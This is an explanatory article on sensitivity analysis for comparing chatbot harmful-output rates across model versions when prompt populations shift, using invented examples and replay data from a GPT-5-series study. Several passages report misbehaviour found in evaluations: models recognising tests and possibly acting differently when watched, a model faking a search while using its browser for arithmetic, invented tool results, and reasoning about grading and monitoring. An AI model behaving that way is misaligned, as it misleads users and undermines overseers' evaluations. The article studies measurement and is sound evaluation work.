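# Sensitivity analysis for comparing harmful-output rates across model versions when the prompts may differ in hidden ways

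## Why can a harmful-output rate change when the model has not become safer or more dangerous?

AI developers now report how often a deployed chatbot produces output that their policies forbid, such as harassment or sexual content, and report the figure again after releasing a new version some months later. If the figure has changed, the model may have changed, but so may the people using it or the things they ask of it. Sensitivity analysis, which medicine and the social sciences have used for decades, is a family of statistical methods for comparisons like this one, where the groups were not randomised. It calculates how large an unrecorded difference between two groups would have to be to account for the difference in their outcomes.

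Suppose a chatbot receives two kinds of prompt. It responds harmfully to ordinary prompts 10 times in 100,000 and to risky ones 1,010 times in 100,000. In spring, 2% of its prompts are risky, so its overall rate is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 1,010 = 30 per 100,000. In summer, the company releases a new version that behaves the same as the old one on every prompt, but 5% of the prompts are now risky. The overall rate doubles to 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,010 = 60 per 100,000 because a larger share of the prompts are risky, even though the model is no more dangerous than before.

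Suppose instead that the new version is safer by a fifth on both kinds of prompt. Its rates are then 8 and 808, which average 48 on the summer's mix of prompts. The overall rate has risen by 60% from spring to summer, even though the rate on each kind of prompt has fallen by 20%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

| Harmful responses per 100,000 | Ordinary prompts | Risky prompts | Overall, if 2% are risky | Overall, if 5% are risky |
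|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10 | 1,010 | 30 | 60 |
| New version, a fifth safer | 8 | 808 | 24 | 48 |

The company sees only the 30 and the 48. It cannot see the other two overall figures because the old version never received the summer prompts and the new version never received the spring prompts.

### Splitting the change in two

A harmful-output rate is the share of sampled responses that a fixed grading procedure labels as harmful, usually expressed per 100,000 responses. A model version is one released state of a deployed system, including its safeguards and its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before each conversation). A version's prompt population is the distribution of inputs, including their conversation history, that the version receives over a stated period.

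Comparing spring with summer is an observational study because the calendar, rather than the analyst, decides which prompts go to which version. In a randomised experiment, chance would decide, so the two prompt populations could differ only by luck. Confounding arises when something that affects the outcome also differs between the groups, as the share of risky prompts does in the example. If the logs marked every prompt as ordinary or risky, the analyst could compare the versions on each type separately, and the paradox would disappear. A hidden difference is harder to handle because it affects harm but the recorded variables do not capture it.

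Write x for a prompt together with its history, and h_a(x) for the probability that version a responds to x harmfully, where a is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new. P_a is the prompt population of version a. The rate R0 is then the average of h0 over the prompts in P0, written E_P0[h0], and R1 is E_P1[h1]. Between those two averages both the model and the prompts change. Adding and subtracting E_P0[h1], the rate that the new version would have had on the old version's prompts, pulls the changes apart:

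R1 − R0 = E_P0[h1 − h0] + (E_P1[h1] − E_P0[h1])

The first term is the model effect, the change in the rate from switching versions on the same prompts. The second is the prompt effect, the change in the rate from switching prompts under the same version. For the safer version in the table, the model effect is 24 − 30 = −6 and the prompt effect is 48 − 24 = +24, which add up to the observed rise of 18.

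Harmful outputs are rare, so people tend to compare their rates as ratios, and the same step becomes a multiplication. On the spring prompts, the new version's rate is 0.8 times the old version's. The change of prompts then doubles the new version's rate, so the observed ratio is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. This doubling is the prompt-mix factor, the ratio by which one version's rate changes when only the prompt population changes.

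The identity is plain arithmetic and holds for any data. The trouble is that it needs E_P0[h1], which ordinary logs do not contain. They hold the old version's responses to old prompts and the new version's responses to new ones. (Replay, in which a developer gives stored conversations to the new version, is an attempt to supply the missing average.)

Demographers and economists have long split differences between populations in this way. Demographers and sociologists use Kitagawa's method, while economists use the Oaxaca-Blinder method. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that the two share an aim but coincide only in special circumstances. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) likens economists' work on gaps in income and health to the newer problem of explaining why a machine-learning model performs differently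 on two datasets.

The decomposition most similar to the two-term identity is in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023). In its running example, a model trained on West Virginia census data predicts employment with 70% accuracy there and 61% in Maryland. The paper splits the drop into three terms, using a shared population made up of cases common in both states. The first term is the change in accuracy from West Virginia's cases to the shared ones. The second is the change when the relation between a person's characteristics and employment switches from West Virginia's to Maryland's, with the shared cases held fixed. The third is the change from the shared cases to Maryland's. The method needs the shared population because the two states' relations can be compared only on cases that both datasets contain.

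### Which prompts should the comparison use?

The identity holds equally well if the model effect is measured on the new traffic instead of the old. Adding and subtracting E_P1[h0] instead gives a model effect of 48 − 60 = −12 and a prompt effect of +30, and the total is still 18. The model effect has no definite value until someone names the target population, which is the population on which the versions are to be compared.

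The choice of traffic matters little in this example because the new version is a fifth safer on either one. It matters a great deal when a version improves on some prompts and gets worse on others. Suppose the new version responds harmfully to 1 in 100,000 ordinary prompts and 1,301 in 100,000 risky ones. On the spring's prompts, its rate is 27 per 100,000 and the old version's is 30, so the new version is 10% safer. On the summer's prompts, the rates are 66 and 60, so it is 10% more harmful. The comparison reverses when risky prompts exceed 3% of the traffic.

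Both answers are valid. A company that wants to know whether an upgrade served its existing users better should use the old traffic. Someone asking what difference the release made to the people who used it should use the new traffic. Over a long run of releases, there is a good case for a fixed third population, because otherwise each comparison uses a different population and the effects cannot be added up across releases. Another option is the shared population of Cai and colleagues, which weights each kind of case by pq/(p + q), where p and q are the frequencies of that kind in the two populations. For the invented traffic, this gives a population with 2.9% risky prompts, on which the uneven version is better by about 0.4 per 100,000, or practically nothing.

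Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions hardly depended on which formula they used for the shared population. That is reassuring about their data, but it does not cover the larger choice between using old traffic and using new traffic. A shared population also excludes prompts that occur in only one version's traffic. If a release adds a tool that the old version lacked, people will send prompts that have no counterpart in the old logs, and a comparison limited to the shared population will not measure how the model responds to them.

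A harmful-output rate can also change because the safeguards around the model changed. OpenAI describes its protections as layers of refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and abuse detection after the fact. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that check the model's internal activations for signs of cyber abuse, and for the later Astra model, it did further work on the refusals. Comparing such releases as deployed measures the combined effect of the model and its safeguards. To isolate the model's effect, evaluators have to hold the filters fixed or grade outputs before the filters act. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) bases its estimates for representative traffic on outputs graded before filtering, so OpenAI expects the rates in deployment to be lower.

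One product name can also cover several versions in the sense used here. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared how much misbehaviour rates changed within a single GPT-5-series deployment and between neighbouring ones. They warn that system prompt updates and other mid-deployment adjustments confound the comparison.

### Asking both versions the same questions

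A fixed test set removes the prompt effect. Because both versions answer the same prompts, the difference in rates is a model effect, with the test set as its target population. Many public claims of progress rest on such comparisons. OpenAI, for instance, calls GPT-6 Astra safer than GPT-5.6 Sol based on challenging requests from production and from red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's explanation, from November 2026, that when developers call a new model safer than the last one, they mean it got better results on tests that somebody designed.

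Deliberately difficult test sets do not resemble what real users send. OpenAI published rates for both kinds of conversation for GPT-5.5. On its difficult set, the model avoided forbidden output in 82.2% of harassment cases, so 17.8% contained a violation. On conversations that broadly represent ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of turns would be marked as potential violations. The first violation rate is more than 300 times the second, and OpenAI warns that results from the difficult set do not represent average traffic.

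A test that gets the level of harmful output wrong can also get the direction of change wrong, which is the more serious error. The uneven version above would look 29% worse on a test of risky prompts alone, although it was 10% safer on the spring's traffic. Williams and colleagues offer some evidence that this happens in practice. Among categories of forbidden content whose production rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, OpenAI's challenging prompts predicted the direction of change correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Some of those misses may reflect changes in traffic, since the production rates mix model and prompt effects.

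The way the challenging prompts were selected also biases the comparison, because they are prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. A new version that was just as harmful overall would fail on a partly different set of prompts, so it would tend to look safer when tested on prompts that earlier models failed.

Tests are also easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use. It classed at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. These were coding tasks, exam questions and tests for scheming, so the figure may not apply to harassment prompts. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, h1 on the test set differs from h1 in real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI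 model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the settings tested.

The choice of questions can greatly affect a comparison between model versions, as an early dispute showed. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on identical tasks. One of their findings was that GPT-4 had become much worse at recognising prime numbers, which many readers took as proof that the model was deteriorating. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime.

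The primality test used a dataset that Zhang and colleagues had built for *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). It contains 500 random primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the correct answer is always yes. This suited their study of how models justify errors, because a model that wrongly denies that a number is prime can be expected to invent a factorisation. But it is a poor test of change between versions. Narayanan and Kapoor gave the same GPT-4 snapshots 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Accuracy from March to June therefore falls sharply on primes alone, would rise sharply on composites alone, and would hardly change on an even mixture.

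Chen, Zaharia and Zou later reported that GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, on primes and composites together. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with a factor below 30, which are the easiest to spot, so the two sets of composites may not have been equally hard. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguished capability from behaviour. In their view, the June snapshot had lost no ability, because the March one was only guessing. That distinction is less reassuring for harmful outputs, because the rate measures behaviour. A new default response is a real change in h, even if nobody can call it better or worse overall before settling how often each kind of question comes up.

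### Three ways for a measured difference to mislead

The identity applies to true rates. A published rate comes from a finite sample and a fallible grader, so sampling and grading errors can change it, as can hidden differences between prompts.

Sampling error is the most familiar reason the measured rate can change when the model has not. If the true rate is 30 harmful outputs per 100,000 responses, a sample of 100,000 will contain 30 on average, with a standard error of about 5.5 (the square root of 30). With 10 million responses, the standard error of the rate falls to about 0.55 per 100,000.

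Grading error can also change the measured rate, because when harm is rare, even a tiny rate of false alarms can outnumber the harmful responses. Suppose the grader catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 20 in every 100,000 harmless ones. If the true rate is 30 per 100,000, the measured rate is 27 + 20 = 47. If the new version phrases its answers in a way that raises the false alarms to 40, the measured rate rises to 67 with no change in harm or in prompts. A larger sample would not correct this error and would only give a more precise estimate of the 67.

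Even when the same grader scores both versions, its errors can distort the comparison if they are more common for one version. OpenAI reports two possible cases in the GPT-5.5 card. On the difficult test set, the share of responses flagged as hate rose from 5.7% for GPT-5.4 to 13.2% for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. On representative prompts, GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often, but OpenAI suspects that removing identifying details from the conversations causes false alarms, possibly at different rates for the two models. The usual remedy is to have people check a sample of the grader's labels for each version.

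Collecting more responses does not remove the effect of hidden prompt differences either. In the first example, the two versions behave identically, but their rates are 30 and 60 per 100,000. With 100,000 responses from each version, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 11 to 49 per 100,000. With 10 million from each, it runs from about 28 to 32. The larger sample only narrows the interval around a difference that no change in the model caused.

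An analyst cannot measure the size of the hidden difference from the logs, so a sensitivity analysis takes it as an input. For the safer version in the table, the observed ratio is 48/30 = 1.6, so prompts alone could have produced the rise if the prompt-mix factor was 1.6 or more. The reader can then judge whether a change in traffic could plausibly have reached this break-even value. The analysis can also give a range. If the analyst assumes that the change of prompts multiplied or divided the rate by at most 1.25, the new version's rate on the old prompts is between 1.28 and 2 times the old version's. If the assumed limit is 2 instead, the range widens to between 0.8 and 3.2.

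The true ratio in the invented case is 0.8, so the narrower range misses it and would lead readers to judge a safer version more dangerous. The wider range includes 0.8 at its very edge, but is consistent with both an improvement and a serious decline in safety. Neither range is a corrected estimate, and further analysis of the two published rates would not show which limit to believe. That requires knowing how much prompt populations actually change between releases.

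## How much do prompt populations change between real releases?

A developer that stores its users' conversations can measure this directly by giving one model prompts from two different periods and comparing the harmful-output rates. Because the model is the same both times, any difference beyond sampling error comes from the prompts. OpenAI has run such comparisons on its GPT-5 series to forecast, before release, how often a new model would misbehave. Williams and colleagues published the rates in enough detail to calculate prompt-mix factors for two real changes of model.

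### How replay works

Williams and colleagues call their form of replay "deployment simulation". They pick user messages uniformly at random from a released model's recent traffic and keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message. This prefix includes the released model's earlier replies. A candidate model then writes the next reply in a setting that imitates production. Automated auditors search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and graders built on GPT-5 Thinking label each reply for the known kinds. If OpenAI releases the candidate, the team runs the same graders on the candidate's real traffic to check the simulation's forecast.

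In the paper's notation, X→Y means model X replying to prefixes from model Y's deployment. For example, 5.1→5 means GPT-5.1 replying to prefixes from conversations people had with GPT-5. If GPT-5 is the old version and GPT-5.1 the new one, the harmful-output rate for 5.1→5 estimates E_P0[h1], the average missing from ordinary logs.

The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5 (August to November 2025), GPT-5.1 (November to December 2025) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025 to January 2026), and 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The graders looked for 11 categories of forbidden content, such as hate or sexual material, and nine categories of misaligned conduct, such as inventing a tool's results.

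These conversations come only from ChatGPT users of the "Thinking" models who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out Temporary Chats, employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, API traffic, and any conversation with a file attached. Someone who wants forbidden content may well prefer a Temporary Chat, so the level of harm and how it changes could both differ in the omitted traffic.

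Replay covers only one reply, so it cannot capture how users would have reacted to the new model over several turns. Simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments. The replayed conversations look real to GPT-5.2, which classified 5.1% of them as tests, about the same share as for real conversations.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Replay usually predicts correctly whether a production rate will rise or fall, which matters if it is used to separate the effects of models from those of prompts. Across nine kinds of forbidden content and three releases, the production rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 for OpenAI's challenging prompts. Across all 20 categories, replay was right for 84% of the large changes. When small changes in forbidden content are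 included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. Focusing on large changes is reasonable because sampling error can easily reverse the sign of a small one, but nobody knows before a release which categories will change a lot.

The forecast sizes are less accurate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The median change in production rates across the 27 cases of forbidden content, calculated from the published rates, is also about a factor of 1.5, so the typical forecast error was about as large as the typical change.

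That partly explains why the study's main hypothesis failed. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the prediction that replay would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than a naive rule that assumes no change from GPT-5.2. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts. Replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse than the naive rule's (p = 0.66). Replay was closer by the ratio of forecast to outcome in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The test of a second hypothesis, that replay would beat the challenging prompts, gave p = 0.047. The team does not treat this result as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the challenging-prompt baseline after seeing the outcomes.

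The team divided the error for GPT-5.4 into two components. Environment error is the gap between GPT-5.4's replay on its own users' prefixes (5.4→5.4) and its real production rate. The model and the prompts match, so apart from sampling error, this gap comes from differences between the replay system and the real one, such as tools that behave differently. Prefix error is the gap between 5.4→5.2 and 5.4→5.4. Only the source of the prompts differs between these two replays, so prefix error is a prompt-mix factor.

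Environment error was the largest source of error in the worst forecasts. The largest miss involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the production rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The team suspects that its sampling pipeline differed from the production pipeline, and it has since addressed the fault. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

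When ChatGPT's traffic changed from GPT-5.2's to GPT-5.4's, the new prompts raised or lowered GPT-5.4's rates by a factor of at most about 2.5. The authors found it somewhat surprising that prompts mattered less than engineering. This is good news for forecasters but less reassuring for anyone comparing two published rates, because a factor of 2.5 is larger than most of the changes in those rates.

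### Separating the model from the prompts

The paper does not list prompt-mix factors for the two earlier changes, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. The factors, splits and intervals below are new calculations from the paper's table of replay rates for nine kinds of forbidden content, and Williams and colleagues have not endorsed them.

For the change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, write r(X→Y) for the replay rate. Then

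r(5.1→5.1) / r(5→5) = [r(5.1→5) / r(5→5)] × [r(5.1→5.1) / r(5.1→5)]

The first bracket is a model factor because it compares the two models on GPT-5's traffic. The second is the prompt-mix factor because it compares GPT-5.1's results on both models' traffic. The target population is GPT-5's traffic. Using GPT-5.1's traffic instead would require GPT-5's rates on that traffic, which the paper doesn't give.

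This calculation relies on the inference that each older model was replayed on prefixes from its own users, so that both models answered the same prompts. For each release, the table lists a replay rate for both models but doesn't specify whose prefixes the older one received. The paper's charts support the inference. They show GPT-5.1 replayed on both GPT-5's prefixes and its own, and the table lists two rates for hate for GPT-5.1, 20.2 per 100,000 where it is the newer model and 37.9 where it is the older. The 20.2 is the forecast from GPT-5's traffic, so the 37.9 should come from GPT-5.1's own.

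For GPT-5.2, the charts include a third set of prefixes, GPT-5's, so elimination alone does not show which set the rates came from. But in all nine categories, GPT-5.2's rates as the older model are closer to its production rates than the forecasts from GPT-5.1's traffic were, as one would expect if those rates came from GPT-5.2's own users.

The clearest example is hate, where the production rate rose from 11.4 per 100,000 under GPT-5 to 38.0 under GPT-5.1, a factor of 3.3. In replay, GPT-5's rate was 12.2 on its own users' prefixes and GPT-5.1's was 20.2 on the same prefixes, which gives a model factor of 1.66. On its own users' prefixes, GPT-5.1's rate was 37.9 rather than 20.2, which gives a prompt-mix factor of 1.88. Multiplying the two factors gives a rise of 3.1×, close to the one in production. GPT-5.1 does seem to have been worse than GPT-5, but slightly more than half of the rise,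 measured on a log scale, came with the change in prompts.

At the next release, in December, hate fell back from 38.0 to 17.8. Replay divides this fall into a model factor of 0.73 and a prompt-mix factor of 0.52. In November, the change in prompts had nearly doubled the rate. Much of both movements therefore came from the traffic, but a reader with only the production figures would have seen one model triple the rate of hate and its successor reverse most of the increase.

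For sexual content, GPT-5.2 was a third safer than GPT-5.1 on the old prompts, but the production rate rose by two-thirds in the same release. On GPT-5.1's prefixes, the rate fell from 56.2 with GPT-5.1 to 37.8 with GPT-5.2, while the production rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. On prefixes from its own users, GPT-5.2's rate was 100.3, which makes the prompt-mix factor 2.65. This real case closely resembles the Simpson's paradox in the invented chatbot example. It is also the only large change in forbidden content whose direction replay failed to forecast. Replay on old prompts measures the model effect, so it forecasts the wrong direction whenever the change in prompts moves the rate further the opposite way.

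Non-violent wrongdoing, which covers help with crimes such as fraud, is a more ordinary case. The production rate fell from 23.6 to 13.2 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, a drop of 44%. The replayed rate on the old prefixes fell from 30.4 to 22.3, or 27%, and the change of prompts lowered it by another 12%. Together these account for a 35% fall, and the rest comes from the mismatch between replay and production, which was larger for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1. The model and the prompts both lowered the rate, so a reader who attributed the whole published drop to the model would be right that it improved but would overstate by how much.

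The table gives all 18 factors. A value of 2 means that the rate doubled, and 0.5 that it halved.

| Category | GPT-5 to 5.1: production | Model | Prompts | GPT-5.1 to 5.2: production | Model | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 3.3 | 1.66 | 1.88 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Harassment | 2.2 | 1.40 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| Sexual content | 0.76 | 1.11 | 0.86 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 2.65 |
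| Sexual content involving minors | 3.9 | 1.53 | 2.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.56 | 0.55 | 1.03 | 1.26 | 0.42 | 4.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.43 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Violence | 1.47 | 1.81 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.56 | 1.70 |
| Self-harm | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.18 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 4.8 |
| Extremism | 17.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

In these two releases, the change of prompts moved the rates about as much as the change of model did. The median prompt-mix factor was 1.44 and the median model factor was 1.47, counting a fall by a given factor as the same size as a rise by that factor.

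The distribution has a long tail. The root mean square of the factors' natural logarithms is 0.68, equivalent to a factor of almost 2. Twelve of the 18 factors fall outside the range from 1/1.25 to 1.25, the narrower limit tried on the invented chatbot, and four fall outside one half to 2. Eleven factors are above 1 and seven are below, so the prompts did not consistently become riskier or safer.

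### How far to trust these factors

The largest factors are based on very few harmful responses. Williams and colleagues add half a case to each count before computing a replay rate, so that a count of zero does not produce a rate of zero. Undoing this adjustment for the rates behind the prompt-mix factors gives whole numbers of cases in samples of about 185,000 responses. The factor of 4.8 for self-harm comes from comparing two cases with 11. No sample contains more than three extremism cases. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

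Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the factors for sexual content, hate and violent wrongdoing. The factor of 2.65 for sexual content compares 70 cases with 185, and its 95% interval for sampling error runs from about 2.0 to 3.5. The factor for hate is 1.88, with an interval from about 1.3 to 2.8. The factor for violent wrongdoing is 4.2, which compares 11 cases with 48 and has an interval from 2.2 to 8.1. For non-violent wrongdoing, the factor is 0.88 and the interval runs from 0.56 to 1.4, so the change in prompts may have had no effect.

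Sampling error also inflates the overall spread, so the true prompt-mix factors probably vary somewhat less than the raw ones. Without extremism and self-harm, 14 factors remain, and the root mean square of their logarithms is 0.63. Sampling error alone would produce about 0.27. Removing it (by subtracting the squares) leaves about 0.56, which corresponds to a factor of 1.75.

The 5.2→5.1 rate is the numerator of the model factor and the denominator of the prompt-mix factor. If that run happened to produce too few harmful responses, GPT-5.2 would look safer than it is and its users' prompts would look more dangerous than they are. The self-harm results fit this pattern, with a model factor of 0.18 and a prompt-mix factor of 4.8.

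The same could happen across many categories at once if the replay system changed between runs. The team improved its pipeline after releasing GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.2 was replayed on its own prefixes with the improved pipeline and on GPT-5.1's prefixes with the earlier one, part of each December factor reflects the difference between the pipelines. There is some reason to suspect this, because GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-5.1 on GPT-5.1's prefixes in all nine categories.

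Still, GPT-5.2 was also safer than GPT-5.1 on the challenging prompts, which are a fixed test set. It did better in eight categories and tied at zero in the ninth, extremism. For sexual content, the share of unsafe responses fell from 6.6% to 3.9%. The test set is biased towards newer models, but GPT-5.1 still scored worse than GPT-5 in eight of the nine categories. The replay run and the challenging prompts therefore both suggest that GPT-5.2 produced less forbidden sexual content than GPT-5.1 on fixed prompts, while the rate in production went up. Both results support the conclusion that the production prompts changed.

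The gap between replay and production rates gives another check on the size of the pipeline problem. When GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 answered their own users' prefixes, the median gap over the same nine categories was a factor of 1.2. That is smaller than the median prompt-mix factor of 1.4, and it includes sampling error. The main exception is harassment, where GPT-5.1's production rate was 70.4 per 100,000 but its replay rate on its own prefixes was 34.2. The production harassment rate more than doubled when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, but in replay the model and prompt changes together account for a rise of only about a quarter, so most of the increase remains unexplained.

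Even if every factor were exact, the 18 would not be independent observations, because they come from two changes of traffic in one product at one company. A new group of users who like violent role-play, for example, could raise several categories together. The prefixes also include earlier replies from whichever model was deployed at the time, so a "prompt" effect may partly come from the model. The factors are a much better guide than a guess to how much traffic changes can matter, but they cannot show that a factor of 5 never happens.

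### Changes while the model stays the same

Prompts change even while the same model is deployed. Williams and colleagues compared weekly misbehaviour rates within each deployment and between neighbouring ones, leaving out GPT-5.4 because its window was too short. The median variation was greater within deployments than between them. Above the 75th percentile, variation was greater between deployments, so the largest changes tended to come with a new model.

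Taken at face value, this means that a typical category's rate can change as much over a few ordinary weeks as it does with an upgrade. But system prompt updates during a deployment confound the comparison, and sampling error probably contributes too. GPT-5's sample of 200,000 conversations spans 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from samples of that size, a category such as hate, at 11.4 per 100,000, would average only one or two cases a week, and its rate would vary widely even if the prompts never changed. The finding is a good reason to distrust comparisons between single weeks, but it is weaker evidence about how quickly prompts change.

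The dates of the samples matter too. GPT-5's window covers late summer and autumn, GPT-5.2's includes Christmas and the New Year, and GPT-5.4's is two weeks in March. Williams and colleagues say that the mix of conversations can shift with seasonal patterns, world events, new tools and connectors, and privacy updates that change which data are available. Nobody has tested which of these, if any, caused the rise in sexual content in December. Williams and colleagues suggest drawing prefixes from only the most recent weeks of the old deployment, so that the prompts in the forecast are closer to those the new model will receive.

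The cause of a change in a measured rate can also be hard to date. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) tracks the scores of an AI agent that conducts interviews. The largest shift in its adjusted quality index, 0.34 standard deviations, fell between late May and the start of June, seven weeks after the last production update. The update may have taken several batches to show its full effect, someone may have changed the production system without recording it, or different people may have started taking the interviews. The change log was not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Comparing scores from just before and just after the update would have missed the shift, while comparing April with June would have made it look like an effect of the update.

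The match between old prompts and current use weakens further over longer periods. Rates estimated by replaying public ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 differed from recent production rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found the largest errors in categories involving tool use. People now use the models for tasks that rarely appear in those older conversations.

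OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another such shift, this one inside the company. When OpenAI replayed employees' coding tasks with the new model, it found more reasoning about grading and monitoring than it had measured earlier for GPT-5.6, and took the difference as a sign that the conversations had changed. It therefore compared the two models on the same 54,218 tasks. Its monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 times for Astra.

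## Which prompt differences can be adjusted for, and which stay hidden?

An analyst who cannot replay stored conversations can still remove part of the prompt effect by statistical adjustment. Companies usually record some facts about each prompt, such as its topic, language and length, whether it came through a website or a phone app, and the age of the account. If role-play makes up more of the new version's traffic than of the old one's, the analyst can recalculate the new version's rate as though role-play had kept its old share.

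### Giving both versions the same recorded mix

Direct standardisation is the simplest way to adjust for recorded differences between prompts. The analyst calculates the new version's harmful-output rate for each recorded type of prompt, then averages those rates, weighting each by that type's share of the old version's prompts. For example, if the invented chatbot's logs mark each prompt as role-play or not, the analyst can adjust for a change in the share of role-play prompts.

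| Recorded topic | Old version: share of prompts | Old version: harmful per 100,000 | New version: share of prompts | New version: harmful per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 10% | 120 | 20% | 144 |
| Everything else | 90% | 20 | 80% | 24 |
| All prompts | 100% | 30 | 100% | 48 |

On its own traffic, the new version's rate is 0.20 × 144 + 0.80 × 24 = 48. With the old topic shares, it would be 0.10 × 144 + 0.90 × 24 = 36. The change in topics therefore accounts for 12 points of the 18-point rise. The remaining 6 points, from 30 to 36, make the model look 20% more harmful.

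Inverse-probability weighting reaches the same figure by counting some responses more heavily than others. It uses the propensity score, the probability that a prompt went to the new version given its recorded variables. If each log holds a million prompts, 200,000 of the 300,000 role-play prompts went to the new version, so their score is 2/3. For the other prompts, it is 800,000 out of 1,700,000, or about 0.47. To make the new log resemble the old one, the analyst gives each new response a weight of (1 − e)/e, where e is its score. Each role-play response then counts as half a response, and every other response counts as 1.125. The 288 harmful role-play responses count as 144 and the 192 other harmful responses count as 216, which makes 360 in a million, or 36 per 100,000.

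The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) proves that the two methods are equivalent and applies them to an invented trial of 20 heart patients. Patients who received a transplant died 1.26 times as often as those who did not, but the investigators had given transplants to 75% of the critical patients and only 50% of the rest. Either method brings the ratio to exactly 1, because the patients' condition was the only thing that made the groups differ.

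The propensity score is most useful when there are many recorded variables. Twenty topics, 30 languages, five bands of length, four product surfaces and five bands of account age make 60,000 combinations. A sample of 200,000 conversations would average about three per combination and, at a rate of 30 per 100,000, would contain only 60 harmful responses. Analysts therefore estimate the score with a model, often a logistic regression, that uses all the variables to predict which log a prompt came from. Prompts with the same true score have similar distributions of the recorded variables whichever version received them, as *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* explains for medical treatments.

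Matching uses the same information to form pairs. The analyst pairs each new prompt with an old one that has the same recorded values, or a similar score, and discards the rest. Rosenbaum's Gamma, a sensitivity parameter, limits how unequal the odds of going to the new version may be within such a pair. If no prompt can appear in two pairs, the invented logs yield 100,000 role-play pairs and 800,000 others. The rates become 31.1 and 37.3, and their ratio is still 1.2. But the target population is now 11% role-play instead of 10%, because 100,000 of the old prompts had no match. This shift is harmless here but can be larger in practice. *Propensity Score Methods for Confounding Control in Observational Studies of Therapeutics* (Hurwitz, Rathnayaka and colleagues, 2024) warns that different uses of the score can produce effects with meaningfully different interpretations.

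### When the recorded variables are not enough

The adjusted comparison in the table gives the wrong answer. As in the first example, the new version is a fifth safer on ordinary and risky prompts alike. But the risky share rose from 11% in spring to 17% in summer among role-play prompts, and from 1% to 2% among the others. If the log records only the topic, standardisation can't adjust for these increases. It lowers the new version's rate from 48 to 36, still above its true rate of 24 on the spring prompts. The change of topics multiplied the rate by 1.33 and the hidden change within topics multiplied it by 1.5, which together give the prompt-mix factor of 2.

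The harmful-output rate rises by the same 20% for role-play prompts and for the other prompts. This agreement is weak evidence of a worse model if the same hidden difference in the prompts could affect both groups.

Standardisation gives the right answer only if, among prompts with the same recorded values, the new version is as likely to respond harmfully to the old prompts as to the new ones. Epidemiologists call this conditional exchangeability. *Causal Inference* notes that the observed data cannot verify it, because it concerns outcomes that never happened. Recording more variables makes the assumption more believable but not testable. Checking that the recorded variables balance after weighting does not test it either, because prompts can be perfectly balanced on topic and still differ greatly in motive. *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* cautions that propensity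 score methods are not "magical remedies" for unmeasured confounding.

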